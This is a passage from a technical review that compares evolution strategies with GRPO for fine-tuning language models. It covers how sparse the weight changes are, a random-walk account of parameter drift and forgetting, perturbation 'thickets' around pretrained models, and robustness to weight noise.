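Ba and colleagues argue that most of the weight changes have no effect on the model's behavior. To test this, they reset the smallest changes to zero. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, training raised GSM8K accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4%. Resetting the smallest 79% of changes lowered it only to 73.0%, and resetting 92% lowered it to 72.1%. They conclude that a sparse subset of larger changes produces the improvement.

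The test does not support a conclusion this strong. The changes roughly follow a bell curve, in which a minority of values is always much larger than the rest. Resetting the smallest 79% of the changes still left 84% of the total distance moved. Even if the useful part were a tiny shift spread evenly over every weight, keeping only the largest fifth of the changes would preserve about two thirds of it, because the shift makes weights more likely to change a lot in the useful direction.

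Rounding may also explain where the largest changes occurred. Ba and colleagues found most of them in normalization weights, which rescale values inside the network and are often close to 1. In one model, 144 weights changed by the same maximum amount, 0.015625. This is twice the gap between adjacent bf16 values just above 1, so the pattern may reflect the number format as much as the importance of those weights.

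### A random walk through the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain the large movements with a simple formula. If the reward is flat in nearly all directions, normalized scores carry almost no information about most weights, and each update moves them at random. After $T$ updates of a model with $d$ weights, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

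With settings of $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$, $T = 100$ and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After four tasks with 100 updates each, the predicted distance was 173 and the measured distance was 173.0. The formula matches these measurements even though it contains nothing about the task, so nearly all of the movement is a random walk.

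GRPO moved only 1.8 over the same four tasks, about a hundredth as far, and in almost perpendicular directions. Models on the straight line between the two solutions still performed about as well as the endpoints, so the two methods had reached the same broad, connected region of good solutions.

A direction that is flat for the training task may not be flat for other tasks. When a model trained on Countdown was then trained on maths, its output probabilities for chemistry questions shifted by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.31 nats with evolution, compared with 0.01 with GRPO. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the evolved model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model's score rose to 78.3%. Evolution did better on instruction following, where its model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3.

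Hoy and colleagues report pronounced forgetting when evolution runs for 300 updates per task and describe it as comparatively stable with 100. But even with 100 updates, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% after the first task to 64.9% after the fourth, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points between seeds. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. GRPO kept its Countdown accuracy on both models.

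### What could explain the disagreement

Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting in the January study to overfitting. Abdi and colleagues showed the model the same 200 puzzles at every update, whereas Ba and colleagues went through about 7,500 GSM8K questions only twice. But overfitting alone doesn't explain why GRPO forgot so little when trained on the same 200 puzzles. Abdi and colleagues slightly penalized GRPO for moving away from the original model's outputs, but GRPO also preserved general knowledge when Hoy and colleagues trained without such a penalty.

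The distance the weights move is another likely cause. Dividing the random-walk formula by the number of weights and taking the square root gives a typical change per weight of $\alpha\sqrt{T/N}$. The table applies this formula to the published settings, with the number of updates for Ba and colleagues estimated from the size of the GSM8K training set.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Updates | Typical change per weight | Other abilities |
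|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.00025 | about 234 | 0.0007 | −0.5 to +1.4 points on average |
| Hoy and colleagues, after one task | 0.00075 | 100 | 0.0014 | MMLU −0.5 points |
| Abdi and colleagues, Countdown | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag about 10% below its best |
| Hoy and colleagues, after four tasks | 0.00075 | 400 | 0.0027 | MMLU −3.7 points |

Abdi and colleagues moved each weight about three times as far as Ba and colleagues did. This distance also explains why HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off, since the weights continue their random walk even when there is nothing left to learn. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the models and tests differ and the largest movement in the table did not cause the largest loss.

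The models also learned very different amounts. Ba and colleagues used models that were already good at GSM8K, and evolution changed their accuracy on it by +3.1, +4.0 and −0.8 points. Countdown required a much larger change, and accuracy in the study by Hoy and colleagues rose from about 20% to 75%. A run that hardly changes a model's performance on the training task is a weak test of whether evolution damages other abilities.

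Forgetting therefore looks like a risk of long runs with small populations, but not an unavoidable result of evolution. Repeating the January experiment with more offspring would test the random-walk explanation. Four times as many offspring would halve the typical change per weight but take four times as much compute per update. Reducing the learning rate to a quarter and taking four times as many steps should have a similar effect if progress adds up linearly. Stopping when the task score levels off requires no extra compute.

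The risk is much smaller if evolution trains only an added module, as with the memory network on Llama 3. The language model's weights stay fixed, so removing the module restores the original model.

### Useful variants near pretrained weights

The random walk explains how far the parameters move, but not how the model learns. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that evolving a large language model's parameters directly should be "ineffective and unstable", because the perturbations in a limited population barely move the model along the best direction. It recommends searching a much smaller space that contains directions relevant to the task.

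Gan and Isola offer a reason why direct search can work anyway. They added random noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and measured the share of perturbed models that improved on a task by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big],$$

where $s$ is the task score. This share rose with model size. They call the surroundings of a large pretrained model a "thicket" of useful variants, in contrast to the needle-in-a-haystack search around a small or untrained one.

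To show how easy the search becomes, they introduced RandOpt, which has no sequence of updates. It makes up to several thousand perturbed copies of the model, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by voting. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy. However, PPO and GRPO each used a single model in the main comparison, and voting improves them too. Keeping only the best copy worked much worse than keeping 50. RandOpt barely helped the smallest pretrained models and scored near zero with models that had no pretraining.

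A small experiment suggests that the variety of the pretraining data affects whether random perturbations can improve a network. Gan and Isola pretrained a network to continue one-dimensional curves, then added noise to it to look for versions that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curves, different perturbations produced different plausible continuations, some close to the line. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network was nearly perfect before any noise was added, and noise could not improve it.

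Across seven tasks, the perturbations that helped most on one task often hurt performance on others, and this specialization increased with model size. This is another reason to expect forgetting, because rewarding performance on a single task favours perturbations that improve it regardless of their effect on other tasks.

Thickets explain the start of fine-tuning better than its later stages. Dailey and colleagues found many offspring that beat the original model, but the parent kept improving even after all its offspring performed worse than it did. A small population can also work without pretraining. The same researchers used only 16 offspring to train a randomly initialized network with 60,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits. That task is far easier than learning language from scratch, where tiny populations did poorly in experiments by Sarkar and colleagues.

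### Solutions that tolerate perturbation

An evolution strategy maximizes the average score of its offspring, so it should favour weights that still work after random changes. Lehman, Chen and colleagues tested this idea on simulated walking robots in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). They compared networks with about 167,000 weights that had reached similar performance through an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm or the policy-gradient method TRPO. The networks from the evolution strategy were much more robust to random changes in their weights.

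Tests on simple two-dimensional landscapes show when this preference helps. With σ = 0.18, the search crossed a gap where the score was zero and had no slope, because some offspring landed on the high ground beyond it. When there was no high ground beyond the edge, the search stayed back from the edge. Gradient descent with momentum, which carries on in its previous direction, crossed the gap but also ran off the edge when there was no high ground beyond it. Training through a hard threshold also depends on being able to cross regions with no slope.

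The preference can also produce a bad final model. On a ring-shaped landscape with a low-scoring hole in the middle, a search with σ = 0.16 settled in the centre of the hole. Most offspring landed on the high-scoring ring, so their average was good, but the unperturbed solution had the lowest possible score. A smaller σ avoided this. With a large σ, it is safer to test the final weights without noise than to rely on the average score of the offspring.

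Later results from language models complicate the robustness claim. Dailey and colleagues found that an amount of noise that barely changed the original model's average reward clearly lowered the trained model's reward after 100 updates, and did so more consistently after 500. Training with evolution had made the models more sensitive to noise on the task they learned. This doesn't contradict Lehman and colleagues, who compared methods at similar performance, because noise can't lower a score much if it is already low. A direct test would train language models to equal accuracy with evolution and with GRPO, then add the same noise to both.
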